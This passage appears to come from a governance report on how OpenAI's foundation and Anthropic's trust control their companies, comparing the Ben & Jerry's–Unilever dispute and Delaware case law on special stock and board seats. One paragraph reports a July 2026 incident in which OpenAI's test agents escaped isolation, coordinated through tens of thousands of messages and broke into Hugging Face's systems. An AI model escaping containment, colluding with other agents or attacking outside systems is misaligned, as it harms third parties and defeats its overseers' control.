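The six people with a named tie make up a majority of the foundation's board and two-thirds of the Group's. These ties don't prove that anyone has acted improperly. A bank that buys ChatGPT for its staff has little reason to want an unsafe model, and OpenAI is probably a small part of its business. Taylor's position is more delicate, because Sierra's products depend on OpenAI's models.

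Both states required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director besides the committee's chair who is not on the Group's board. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's version, which only requires that there be two such directors. California's version requires one "current" foundation director, in addition to the chair, to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the seven who sat on both boards had to leave the Group's. OpenAI said at the time that a second director would "transition" to the foundation alone, which suggests this reading. Adding Christiano gave the foundation a more independent voice but left all the overlapping directors in place.

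Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of AI causing a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

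One director with these views cannot outvote nine, but he could cast a decisive vote if the others were divided, for example over dismissing Altman. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. According to Schizer, bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the Group's non-employee directors to dismiss its chief executive. Previously, a majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

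Altman is the only employee among the Group's nine directors, so dismissing him requires the votes of six of the other eight. Suppose five want to dismiss him and three don't. The five are one vote short on the Group's board and one short of a majority on the foundation's board of eleven. If Kolter or Christiano joins them, they have six votes on the foundation's board. Assuming that board decides by simple majority, they can then remove one of Altman's three supporters from the Group's board. That leaves seven non-employee directors, and the five are more than two-thirds of them, so they can dismiss him.

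### Does the foundation supervise itself?

Critics argue that the foundation's right to appoint the Group's directors means little when the foundation's directors would be appointing themselves. Not For Private Gain wrote that if most of them care mainly about the Group, the foundation's nominal control is "effectively meaningless". The Class N stock would then mostly protect those directors from large investors such as Microsoft. In February 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit partly to defend against a takeover by Musk, which supports this concern.

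Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that even before the restructuring, OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company despite the nonprofit's formal control, at least since the crisis of November 2023. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that a future board could "in theory" dismiss the company's leaders again, but that Altman had made this extremely unlikely by tightening his control over the board. D'Angelo is the only one of the eleven current directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

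OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and makes the mission and the business advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards know what the Group is planning and can act on that knowledge in either role. A separate foundation board would depend on the Group's executives for information, and the 2023 directors were badly hampered by having too little reliable information of their own. Kolter's right to attend the Group's meetings and receive safety information reduces this problem without giving him a vote there.

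The mission-only rule also weakens the criticism as it applies to safety decisions, where directors must by law pursue the same goal on both boards, so the two roles should not conflict. The conflict is greater over fundraising, acquisitions and lobbying, where the Group's directors may weigh profit. It is greatest when the foundation decides whether to remove a director, because most of those voting would be judging themselves or close colleagues.

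The attorneys general dealt with this mainly through training. Each year, directors who serve on both boards must take a course on their separate duties from the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The course can remind directors which role they are in, but it won't make them willing to dismiss a colleague. The states could have required a majority of the foundation's directors to stay off the Group's board. Six of the eleven foundation directors would then be off that board, instead of two, and those six could replace the Group's entire board without the support of anyone on it.

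Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a financial interest. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring took effect, and it holds a warrant for more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the safety committee. The foundation would spend the money on charity, so its directors have no personal claim on it. But a director who wants to fund medical research could still find it hard to halt a model whose profits would pay for that research, even though the mission-only rule forbids weighing any interest except the mission.

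### The campaigners' review of September 2026

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's conduct with 20 of its promises to the states. It rated five "compliant", including the foundation's power over appointments, and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", one partly met and one uncertain, and could not yet judge two whose deadlines had not passed. It found no amendments to the Group's charter since the restructuring.

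The three possible breaches concerned the mission-only rule, the independence of the Group's directors and the resources the Group must give the foundation. California's memorandum requires most of the Group's directors to be independent, but it lets the Group's board decide which relationships would compromise a director's judgment. OpenAI passes a narrow test of independence because Altman is the only employee on the board. Not For Private Gain questioned whether OpenAI met the purpose of the rule, given the directors' business ties.

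The campaigners found no evidence that anyone at the foundation works full-time on overseeing the Group. The foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the foundation's supervisory role. Still, part-time directors without staff would struggle to check the work of thousands of engineers, however strong their legal powers.

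The most serious evidence in the review concerned a security failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its tests three days later.

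The campaigners argued that these decisions raise doubts about whether the Group puts safety first. The incident shows that its safeguards were poor. It is weaker evidence that the directors broke the mission-only rule, because that rule governs what they consider, and there is no public evidence that they knew about the problem or weighed profit against it. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, the committee could not have used its power to stop the tests. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation. In August the company also paused part of the training and testing of its next model, Astra, while it strengthened security.

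Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring, and it based several of its lower ratings on OpenAI's lack of disclosure. OpenAI could answer many of these doubts by releasing the committee's 2024 resolution and its contract with the Group. The Group must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The campaigners asked OpenAI to use the first report, due soon after their review, to explain when the committee had delayed models and what staff it had.

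### Musk's lawsuit and a future listing

Musk's lawsuit could have tested the foundation's control in court, but a jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. The verdict did not decide whether the foundation controls the Group in practice or whether the overlap between their boards is acceptable. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). For the structure's critics, the trial was useful mainly for the sworn testimony about how the committee and the foundation work.

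A stock market listing may be the next test. OpenAI confidentially filed draft listing documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2026, and Altman said in September that the company would not list before 2027. As of November the documents were still confidential, so the public could not read them to learn what would happen to the Class N stock. OpenAI must publish them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

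Companies usually rewrite their charters when they go public, as Anthropic did. OpenAI could keep the Class N stock unchanged, and the foundation could veto any charter that reduced its rights. The greater risk is that the foundation would agree to a reduction because the Group's bankers thought it would raise the share price. Nine of the foundation's directors would already have considered the listing as directors of the Group. The foundation would have to give both attorneys general 21 days' notice, possibly before investors saw the new charter.

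California's memorandum also requires the Group's nominating, pay and audit committees to consist only of independent directors. Stock exchange rules might not require this. If the Group listed on Nasdaq, it would probably qualify for the same controlled-company exemption as Anthropic, because the foundation appoints its whole board. Under the memorandum, Altman could not join the Group's nominating committee, whereas Daniela Amodei can join Anthropic's.

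## Ben & Jerry's: a contract protecting mission directors, tested over 25 years

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the closest tested precedent for the AI companies' arrangements. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever promised in the merger agreement that most of its directors would be independent, choose their own successors and have authority over the company's social mission. In December 2025 a new parent company introduced rules on who could be a director. Within weeks every independent director had gone, although nobody had repealed the promise.

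### What each side received in 2000

Unilever (2000) announced a price of $326 million for a company with annual sales of $237 million. Ben Cohen, who founded Ben & Jerry's with Jerry Greenfield, later put the merger agreement on the public record by attaching it to *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022). Conopco is the American subsidiary through which Unilever made the purchase. Section 6.14 of the agreement set up a board of 11:

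- Seven Class I directors, the independent members. They came at first from the existing board, and a majority of those in office then chose the candidates each year.
- Two Class M directors. Meadowbrook Lane, an outside company, named the first two, and the class chose its own candidates after that.
- One Class U director, whom Unilever named.
- The chief executive, whom Unilever also appointed.

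Unilever was now the only stockholder, so it cast every vote in board elections. It promised to elect whomever each class nominated, and to remove a Class I or Class M director only if most directors of that class asked in writing.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. If a majority reasonably judged that the chief executive was about to damage the brand, it could block a new product, a change in product standards, marketing material or a trademark licence. Unilever kept responsibility for finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give the board. It made the final decision on the annual business plan and could dismiss the chief executive after consulting a committee of two board members in good faith.

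The agreement with Unilever let two directors, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, enforce promises about staff benefits, jobs, wages, the Vermont operations and a venture fund. Food Online (2000) had described a much broader right, reporting that the two could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. Section 9.07 also let individual directors enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors. But only the companies that had signed the agreement could enforce the clauses on the mission, the brand or the chief executive, and Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's.

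Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, nevertheless described the board as permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The independent directors quoted this in a court brief, published as the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The brief is the fullest account of the later disputes, but it comes from one side, and courts have not tested most of its allegations.

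### The Israeli business and the 2022 settlement

According to the brief, the independent directors used their authority for two decades to keep a Vermont factory open, resist cheaper ingredients and adopt product standards that excluded genetically modified crops. A more expensive conflict began when they voted to stop sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. After the company announced the decision in 2021, several American state pension funds sold their Unilever holdings or cut back their business with it, as JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott* recounts. Unilever, as the owner, bore much of the cost of the directors' decision. Fried and Reiter had this kind of conflict in mind when they warned AI investors of "Ben & Jerry's risk".

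Unilever then sold the trademark rights for the Israeli business without the board's consent, and the directors sued in July 2022. The clause most directly at issue, section 6.14(f), let the board block trademark licences that would harm the brand. But it covered only actions "by the CEO", and the parent company had made this sale. Unilever could also cite its responsibility for operations. In a separate suit by investors who had lost money, Judge Lorna Schofield found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott.

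The directors and Unilever settled in December 2022, before any court made a final ruling. Unilever agreed to respect the board's primary responsibility, and the settlement called for the board's approval of decisions affecting the mission or the brand. Cooperation with the board would also count in the chief executive's evaluation. Unilever promised $5 million to organisations that the board's chair would choose and, in an amendment, $20 million over ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

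### Blocked statements and a replaced chief executive

The directors sued again in November 2024 and amended the lawsuit repeatedly during 2025 and 2026 as new disputes arose. They first complained that Unilever had blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and then three more statements about Gaza within six months. They said Unilever also blocked an Inauguration Day post in January 2025 because it mentioned Donald Trump. The directors relied on section 6.14(e), which gave them responsibility for the mission, and section 6.14(i), which forbade Unilever to prevent Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations.

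Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), and its lawyers called the blocked statements partisan. The mission statement attached to the merger agreement gives their argument some support, since it describes the mission as "progressive, nonpartisan". The directors answered that Ben & Jerry's had criticised presidents of both parties and sold a flavour called Pecan Resist in 2018 to oppose Trump's policies.

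The agreement clearly allowed the board to block marketing material, but it was less clear whether the board could publish such material over the parent's objection. The 2022 settlement reaffirmed the directors' authority over public statements, but they still needed the company's staff to post them.

In March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, and gave the directors four days to respond. Section 6.14(c) required good-faith consultation. The directors say Unilever had already decided, and that an executive had warned Stever about the board a year earlier: "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don’t change." Unilever said Stever had resigned voluntarily and the directors had refused to take part in the consultation.

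Even if the directors are right about all this, the clause gave them little power, because Unilever could have consulted them thoroughly for a month and then dismissed Stever anyway. A chief executive whom the parent can dismiss has good reason to side with it in every disagreement, even where the board formally has the last word. The directors say Stever's annual review criticised him for giving in to the board too often.

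### Money with conditions

Under section 6.14(h), Ben & Jerry's had to make charitable contributions, starting at $1.1 million a year and rising with prices and sales. The board decided how much went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which received over $68 million in 24 years. After the directors expanded their lawsuit in 2025, Unilever ordered the foundation's first audit in those 24 years and held back most of a scheduled payment until the audit was over. The directors say the auditors found no wrongdoing. They also say Unilever threatened future funding unless the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, stopped being a trustee of the foundation.

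The foundation joined the lawsuit in March 2026 after its funding stopped, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The company's new parent, Magnum, said it remained committed to funding the foundation.

The parent's position here is stronger than in the dispute over Stever. After the first ten years, the agreement let contributions end if the foundation's activities were no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". It also made funding conditional on trustees not disparaging the company. The 2000 agreement therefore gave the parent a way to apply pressure, although the parent apparently made little use of it for more than two decades.

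### The eligibility rules of December 2025

Unilever separated its ice cream business on 6 December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping just under 20% of the shares. Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change Ben & Jerry's governance. Between 12 and 15 December, it adopted new bylaws and eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's directors.

The most visible rule limited directors to nine years of service, including years already served. Mittal, who had joined in 2007 and become chair in 2018 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), had to leave immediately. Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson had to leave by the end of the year. Magnum also required directors to comply with its code of conduct (Marrow, 2026). By late January, six of the board's eight members had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The remaining two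 were the new chief executive, Jochanan Senf, and Michiel Kruyt, whom Unilever had appointed (CFO Brew, 2026).

Magnum justified the rules as ordinary good governance. FoodNavigator's *Ben and Jerry’s removes three board members following introduction of new rules* (2025) reports that the term limit brought Ben & Jerry's into line with the rest of the group. Dairy Business MEA's *Ben & Jerry’s enforces term limits, removes three board members* (2025) quotes the company as saying the changes would "enhance the brand’s historical social mission". In court, the parent companies argued that the bylaw amendments were lawful and merely codified existing requirements. They also argued that the directors had given up any objection by accepting earlier bylaw changes in 2022.

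Magnum separately said that an investigation had uncovered serious misconduct by Mittal and that she no longer met the criteria for a director. The independent directors rejected the charges in a 26-page letter, published as the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). They say one charge was that she had failed to keep Unilever's threats against Stever secret. They also say Unilever had offered her a prominent post, at a charity it would fund, if she resigned and the directors dropped their lawsuit. Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026.

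The directors' main objection to the term limit was that disqualifying someone amounts to removal, and section 6.14(a) allowed removal only at the written request of the director's own class. Mittal called the rules an "end run around the merger agreement", according to iTiger's *Ben & Jerry's board says more directors face removal*. The agreement also obliged the parent to elect the candidates the class chose, and Mittal had to leave at once, not at the next election. These facts count against a reply the parent might make, that directors served one-year terms and so refusing to re-elect someone is not removal. The agreement set no limit on length of service. It did bar "Ineligible Directors", but defined them as members of the 2000 board who had opposed the sale to Unilever.

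The dispute over the code of conduct is closer. Section 6.14(j) already required every director to follow Unilever's code, so the parent had some basis for requiring them to follow a successor code. The directors said the new code would give Magnum control of their personal phones and social media, but the wording they quoted is narrower and covers devices used for company business. Their better argument was that even if a director breached the code, the parent could not dismiss that director unless the director's class requested it.

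Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former head of the company's social mission whom the independent directors had nominated. Its chief executive had first called the appointment "excellent news". The directors say that days later, Magnum cited bylaws it had adopted after the appointment and applied retroactively. It also changed the quorum rules so that the board could meet without any independent directors.

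The agreement protected the independent directors, who also chose their own successors. Once they were all gone, no Class I director remained to nominate a replacement or make the written request required to remove a director.

### What the court has decided

The merger agreement entitled the parties to court orders against breaches, and in December 2025 the directors asked for a ruling within weeks to stop the removals. They were off the board before any court had decided whether the new rules were lawful. The main ruling so far came on 21 August 2026, when Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) explains that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. Castel wrote that the agreement listed all of the board's powers, and that they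 "do not include the right to sue".

The directors had argued that this reading made their authority worthless, since Unilever would have to sue itself. Castel acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue, but he followed the contract's text. He therefore rejected most of the claims about censored statements without deciding whether Unilever had broken its promises.

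Castel let the former directors challenge the new eligibility rules. This fits section 9.07, which gave individual directors the right to enforce the rules on removal. He also let claims over missed settlement payments continue, and made Magnum the principal defendant in place of Unilever. No reported ruling has decided whether the term limit or the other eligibility rules broke the agreement.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the right governance "as per the merger agreement". If the former directors eventually win, the court will have to decide what to do about successors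 who have been serving for months.

The new directors do not appear to oppose the mission. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their backgrounds in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. The company has also kept campaigning, and told Food Processing that it had recently criticised the Trump administration over postal voting (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). But if Magnum can choose the directors, it can also decide how far such campaigns go. In October, Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a sale to the company's employees, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*, but Magnum said the company was not for sale.

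### How an AI company's charter differs

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no shares. The articles of incorporation attached to the merger agreement let the board amend the bylaws and authorised a single class of common stock, all of which Unilever came to own. The directors therefore depended on Unilever to vote as it had promised, and on a court to enforce the promise if it did not. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation can elect directors themselves because they hold special stock that carries that right.

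A charter is also harder to change than a private agreement, which the parties can amend themselves, according to an opinion published by the Delaware Courts. Amending the Ben & Jerry's agreement required action by the company's own board, where the independent directors had a majority. But in January 2026 the only directors left were two people linked to the parent, who could presumably have approved changes to the mission clauses.

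Special stock also keeps the body that elects mission directors separate from those directors. If all of Anthropic's Class T directors were disqualified, the trust would still exist and could elect others, subject to the condition on its fourth seat. OpenAI's foundation is less separate, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

None of this rules out eligibility rules like Magnum's. Delaware law lets a company's bylaws set qualifications for directors. Suppose Anthropic's founders used their 50.1% to pass a bylaw barring from the board anyone who had served for more than three years or had worked for an AI safety organisation in the past five. The trust could still fill its seats, but not with its most experienced directors or many of the safety specialists it might want. The rule would also apply to the founders' seats, but the founders could easily find other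 candidates who shared their views.

The trust would be safer if Anthropic's charter said that only the trust may set qualifications for its directors. OpenAI's foundation has some protection already, because it can veto bylaw changes that disproportionately harm its Class N stock.

The AI companies' mission directors also have more power over the chief executive, whom they can dismiss if enough of them agree. The Ben & Jerry's board had an independent majority too, but the merger agreement gave Unilever the power to dismiss the chief executive. Charter rights do less to secure money, staff and information, which at both AI companies depend largely on separate contracts.

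A sale could bring an AI company much closer to Ben & Jerry's position. If a larger company bought all of the AI company's stock and replaced the mission elector's special share with a promise in the merger agreement, the buyer would cast every vote and the mission directors would have to sue to enforce the promise. An elector with a veto over the sale could insist on keeping its special share.

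## What Delaware courts enforce: merger clauses, promises of board seats and interference with elections

A mission elector that lost its seats would probably have to ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to restore them. No court appears to have ruled on the reserved seats of an AI company, so the best evidence is how Delaware judges have treated special stock, stockholder agreements and contested elections at other companies. The judges reliably enforce rights that a charter spells out. They also stop some manoeuvres that comply with every written rule but unfairly obstruct an election, though those cases are much harder to predict.

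Delaware precedent supports the basic device, a share with votes but almost no economic value. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), two families each elected two directors of Giant Food, a supermarket chain. To prevent deadlock, the company had issued its lawyer a single share that elected a fifth director and paid no dividends. When the lawyer became president with one family's support, the other family sued. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the share.

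### The words that give a class a vote on a merger

In the earlier example of a seven-seat board, the investors cancelled the trust's share through a merger, because the default class vote in section 242 covers only charter amendments. Drafters can prevent this only if they mention mergers.

In 1983 Warner Communications issued a class of preferred stock to a subsidiary of Chris-Craft Industries. Warner needed the consent of two-thirds of that class to "amend, alter or repeal" any charter provision in a way that harmed the class. In 1989 Time bought about half of Warner's common stock and planned to complete the takeover by merging a Time subsidiary into Warner, which would replace Chris-Craft's shares with preferred stock in Time. In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, Chancellor Allen (1989) refused Chris-Craft a class vote, even though both sides had agreed to assume that the exchange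 would harm it.

Allen reasoned that Chris-Craft would lose its rights because the merger converted its shares into something else, which section 251 allows, and not because of the charter amendment. The amendment would only delete a class of stock that no longer existed. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, a company that follows the statute's procedure for mergers need not also follow its procedure for amendments, even if both would lead to the same result. Allen also noted that the drafters had modelled one of their clauses closely on section 242 and had dealt with mergers explicitly elsewhere in the document.

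Avatex, a company in poor financial shape, tried a more extreme version of this in 1998. It created an empty subsidiary called Xetava and proposed to merge into it. Avatex's preferred stockholders would become common stockholders of Xetava, whose charter contained none of their old protections. They would own about 73% of the new company, but they alleged that their stock already represented all of Avatex's value. Avatex's charter required two-thirds of one class of preferred stock, the First Series, to approve any "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter that materially harmed that class, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

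Delaware's Supreme Court decided that those last six words gave the First Series a vote. Avatex had argued that the clause covered only mergers in which Avatex survived with an amended charter. Chief Justice Veasey (1998), in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, answered that in a consolidation every company involved disappears into a new one, so no old charter is left to amend. The drafters would have had no reason to mention consolidations unless they meant to cover cases where the charter disappeared. Another class of Avatex preferred stock had a similar clause without those six words, and the plaintiffs did not claim that it had a vote on the merger.

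Veasey's guidance to future drafters comes down to this:

| What the charter gives the class | Merger that eliminates its rights | Merger that leaves its rights intact |
|---|---|---|
| A vote on "amendment, alteration or repeal" | No vote | No vote |
| The same, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Vote, if the class is harmed | No vote |
| A vote on any merger | Vote | Vote |

These rules are settled, but the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" may still not protect a mission elector in a cash merger. The Avatex plaintiffs conceded that they would have no vote on a merger that paid them cash for their shares. An investor who receives a fair sum has at least some compensation for the lost rights, but a trust whose share has no economic rights might receive a dollar and lose its board seats. The court did not have to decide whether the concession was correct,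 so a trust could still argue that a cash merger repeals its rights. Giving the trust a vote on any merger would make that argument unnecessary.

OpenAI's foundation can veto harmful charter changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", wording close to the First Series'. Its separate veto over a "Deemed Liquidation Event" would normally cover a cash sale of the company. Together, the two vetoes should let the foundation block both a merger like Avatex's and an ordinary takeover. Anthropic's Class T share generally carries a vote only on directors. If Anthropic's charter requires the trust's consent to amendments but does not mention mergers, under *Warner* the trust would have no vote on a merger that cancelled its share.

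### What the default class vote covers

In the 2024 Fox and Snap ruling, the court denied non-voting stockholders a class vote on limits on their right to sue officers. Its reasoning also shows what section 242's default class vote covers.

In *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) read the word "powers" together with the sections that let companies create classes of stock and require charters to describe those classes. On this reading, the default vote protects the powers that the charter gives to a class, including any that the statute's default rules add to every charter. Seitz relied partly on *Orban v. Field* (1993), in which common stockholders complained that a new issue of preferred stock had cut their voting power below 10%. They had no class vote because each of their shares still carried the same votes.

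This test protects class powers such as the right to fill particular board seats. An amendment that cut the trust's seats from four to three would almost certainly need the trust's consent. Section 242 also requires a class vote before a company increases the number of authorised shares in a class, unless the charter opts out. So if a charter authorises only one special share, the company normally can't create a second without the elector's agreement.

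A court's response is harder to predict if an amendment keeps the elector's seats but makes them less powerful. Suppose Anthropic's charter were changed so that each of the three directors elected by ordinary stockholders cast two votes at board meetings. The trust would still elect four of the seven directors, but the other three could outvote them by six to four. A judge who followed *Orban* might find that Class T had lost nothing the charter promised it. The trust would reply that the right to elect a majority is worthless if the minority can outvote it. No court has decided such a case. The board would have to propose the amendment first, so the trust's directors could stop it if all four voted together.

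### Promises of board seats in a contract

Some founders and investors secure board seats through a contract with the company instead of special stock. Ken Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, signed one in 2014, the day before its shares began trading. The agreement let him choose a majority of the board's candidates, and the board needed his written approval for 18 kinds of decision, including mergers, budgets and the appointment of senior officers. By early 2024 he owned about 6.5% of the equity and held about 40% of the votes, but the agreement still applied.

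A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued, and in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) struck down much of the agreement. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of a company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and the agreement was only a private contract. The bank pointed out that ordinary commercial contracts also restrict boards, as when a lender forbids dividends. Laster thought judges could tell a loan from an agreement whose whole purpose was to decide who governed the company.

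The promises about board seats survived only where they left directors free to use their own judgement. The bank could promise to let Moelis name candidates, nominate them, and take routine steps such as listing them on the voting form. It could not promise that the directors would recommend his candidates, appoint his choice to a vacancy, give his directors a proportionate share of committee places, or keep the board to 11 seats. Directors must be honest with stockholders, for example, so they cannot commit to recommending someone they may think unsuitable.

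Laster added that Moelis could lawfully have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter, and that a single "golden share" would have been enough. Anthropic and OpenAI use this approach with their Class T and Class N stock, respectively.

The ruling threatened many similar agreements, and CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), a Columbia Law School publication, describes lawyers' reaction as swift and very critical. On 17 July 2024, Delaware's governor signed *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18). The section allows a company to promise current or prospective stockholders that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's approval. Such a promise cannot be enforced against the company if it conflicts with the charter or would have been unlawful in the charter.

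The new section covers contracts with stockholders, so Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation could use it, but the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who owned no shares, could not have. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, expects the section to have less practical effect than its wording suggests, because it does not expressly allow individual directors to be parties to the contract. A company could promise to carry out a merger at a stockholder's request, but a director who thought the merger harmful would presumably still have to vote against it.

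### The Supreme Court's answer in 2026

Section 122(18) did not apply to lawsuits that had already begun, so the Moelis case continued. On 20 January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. The fund had waited nearly nine years (Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro, 2026, *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate*).

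Delay mattered because the court classed the disputed terms as "voidable" rather than "void". A voidable term stands until someone challenges it successfully, whereas a void term never has any effect. Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that a company can defend a voidable term, but not a void one, by invoking laches, the rule that bars a claim after unreasonable delay. The court did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a).

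A later case, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), sets out the Supreme Court's new test. A term is voidable rather than void if the company could have achieved the same result by some lawful means, even if it chose the wrong one. Since a charter could have contained everything in the Moelis agreement, none of it was void. In May 2026 the Supreme Court reversed a similar ruling about another company, BRP, on the same grounds.

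The decision indirectly strengthens the OpenAI foundation's vetoes. In 2024, Laster thought it unclear whether even a charter could require a stockholder's approval before a board acted on a merger, because the statute has the board act first and the stockholders vote afterwards. According to Laster, the Supreme Court has now held broadly that nothing in Delaware's corporation law prevents a charter from including such terms. The foundation's vetoes are rights of this kind.

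### A seat in the charter compared with a seat in a contract

*Dollens* itself shows how much weaker a contract right can be. Goosehead Insurance's founders, Mark and Robyn Jones, and other early owners had a contract right to designate the nominees for a majority of the board as long as they held at least 10% of the stock. A stockholder sued, and Goosehead settled by agreeing that its directors need not support those nominees if the directors reasonably decided that doing so would breach their duties. The settlement also made clear that other stockholders could nominate rival candidates. The early owners can still name candidates, but the contract does not guarantee that stockholders will elect them.

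The difference between a charter right and a contract would matter most in an emergency. Suppose a mission director dies a week before the board votes on releasing a risky model. If the charter lets the elector fill the seat as holder of a special share, the elector can usually do so at once by signing a document, and the new director can vote the next day. Anyone who disputes the appointment can ask the Court of Chancery, under section 225 of the corporation law, to decide who lawfully holds the seat. If the elector has only a contract, it must ask the company to nominate or appoint its candidate. If the board refuses, the elector must sue for breach and persuade a judge to order the company to comply, and the company may release the model before the judge rules.

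A charter right is also harder to amend away than a contractual one, but it has limits. Laster cited *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network* (2000), in which the Court of Chancery held that a charter cannot name directors in advance or give them permanent seats. An AI company therefore could not use its charter to make a particular safety researcher a director for life, only to give someone the right to elect that researcher at each election.

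### Boards that obstruct an election

A written right does not help if the people running an election can lawfully frustrate it. In late 1987 Blasius Industries, which owned about 9% of the mining company Atlas, asked the other stockholders to enlarge Atlas's board from seven seats to 15, the most the charter allowed, and to elect eight new directors. Before they could do so, Atlas's directors raised the board to nine, as the investors did in the earlier example, and filled the two new seats themselves, so Blasius could win at most six.

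In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas* (1988), Atlas's directors had the power to add board seats, and the Court of Chancery found that they had acted in good faith because they thought Blasius's financial plan was dangerous. The court still cancelled their two appointments to the new seats, because directors who act mainly to prevent stockholders from electing a new majority need a "compelling justification".

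Few boards could meet that standard, and judges became reluctant to apply it. Delaware's Supreme Court made it part of a more flexible test in *Coster v. UIP* (2023). Marion Coster owned half of UIP, a property company, and she and the owner of the other half could not agree on whom to elect as directors. She asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian to resolve the deadlock. UIP's board responded by selling new shares to a long-serving employee, which left Coster with less than half of the votes.

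The Supreme Court first asked whether the board faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and acted from proper motives. It then asked whether the response was reasonable and did not coerce the stockholders or deprive them of an effective vote. UIP's board passed because appointing a custodian could have let business partners end important contracts, and the board had already planned to give the employee a stake.

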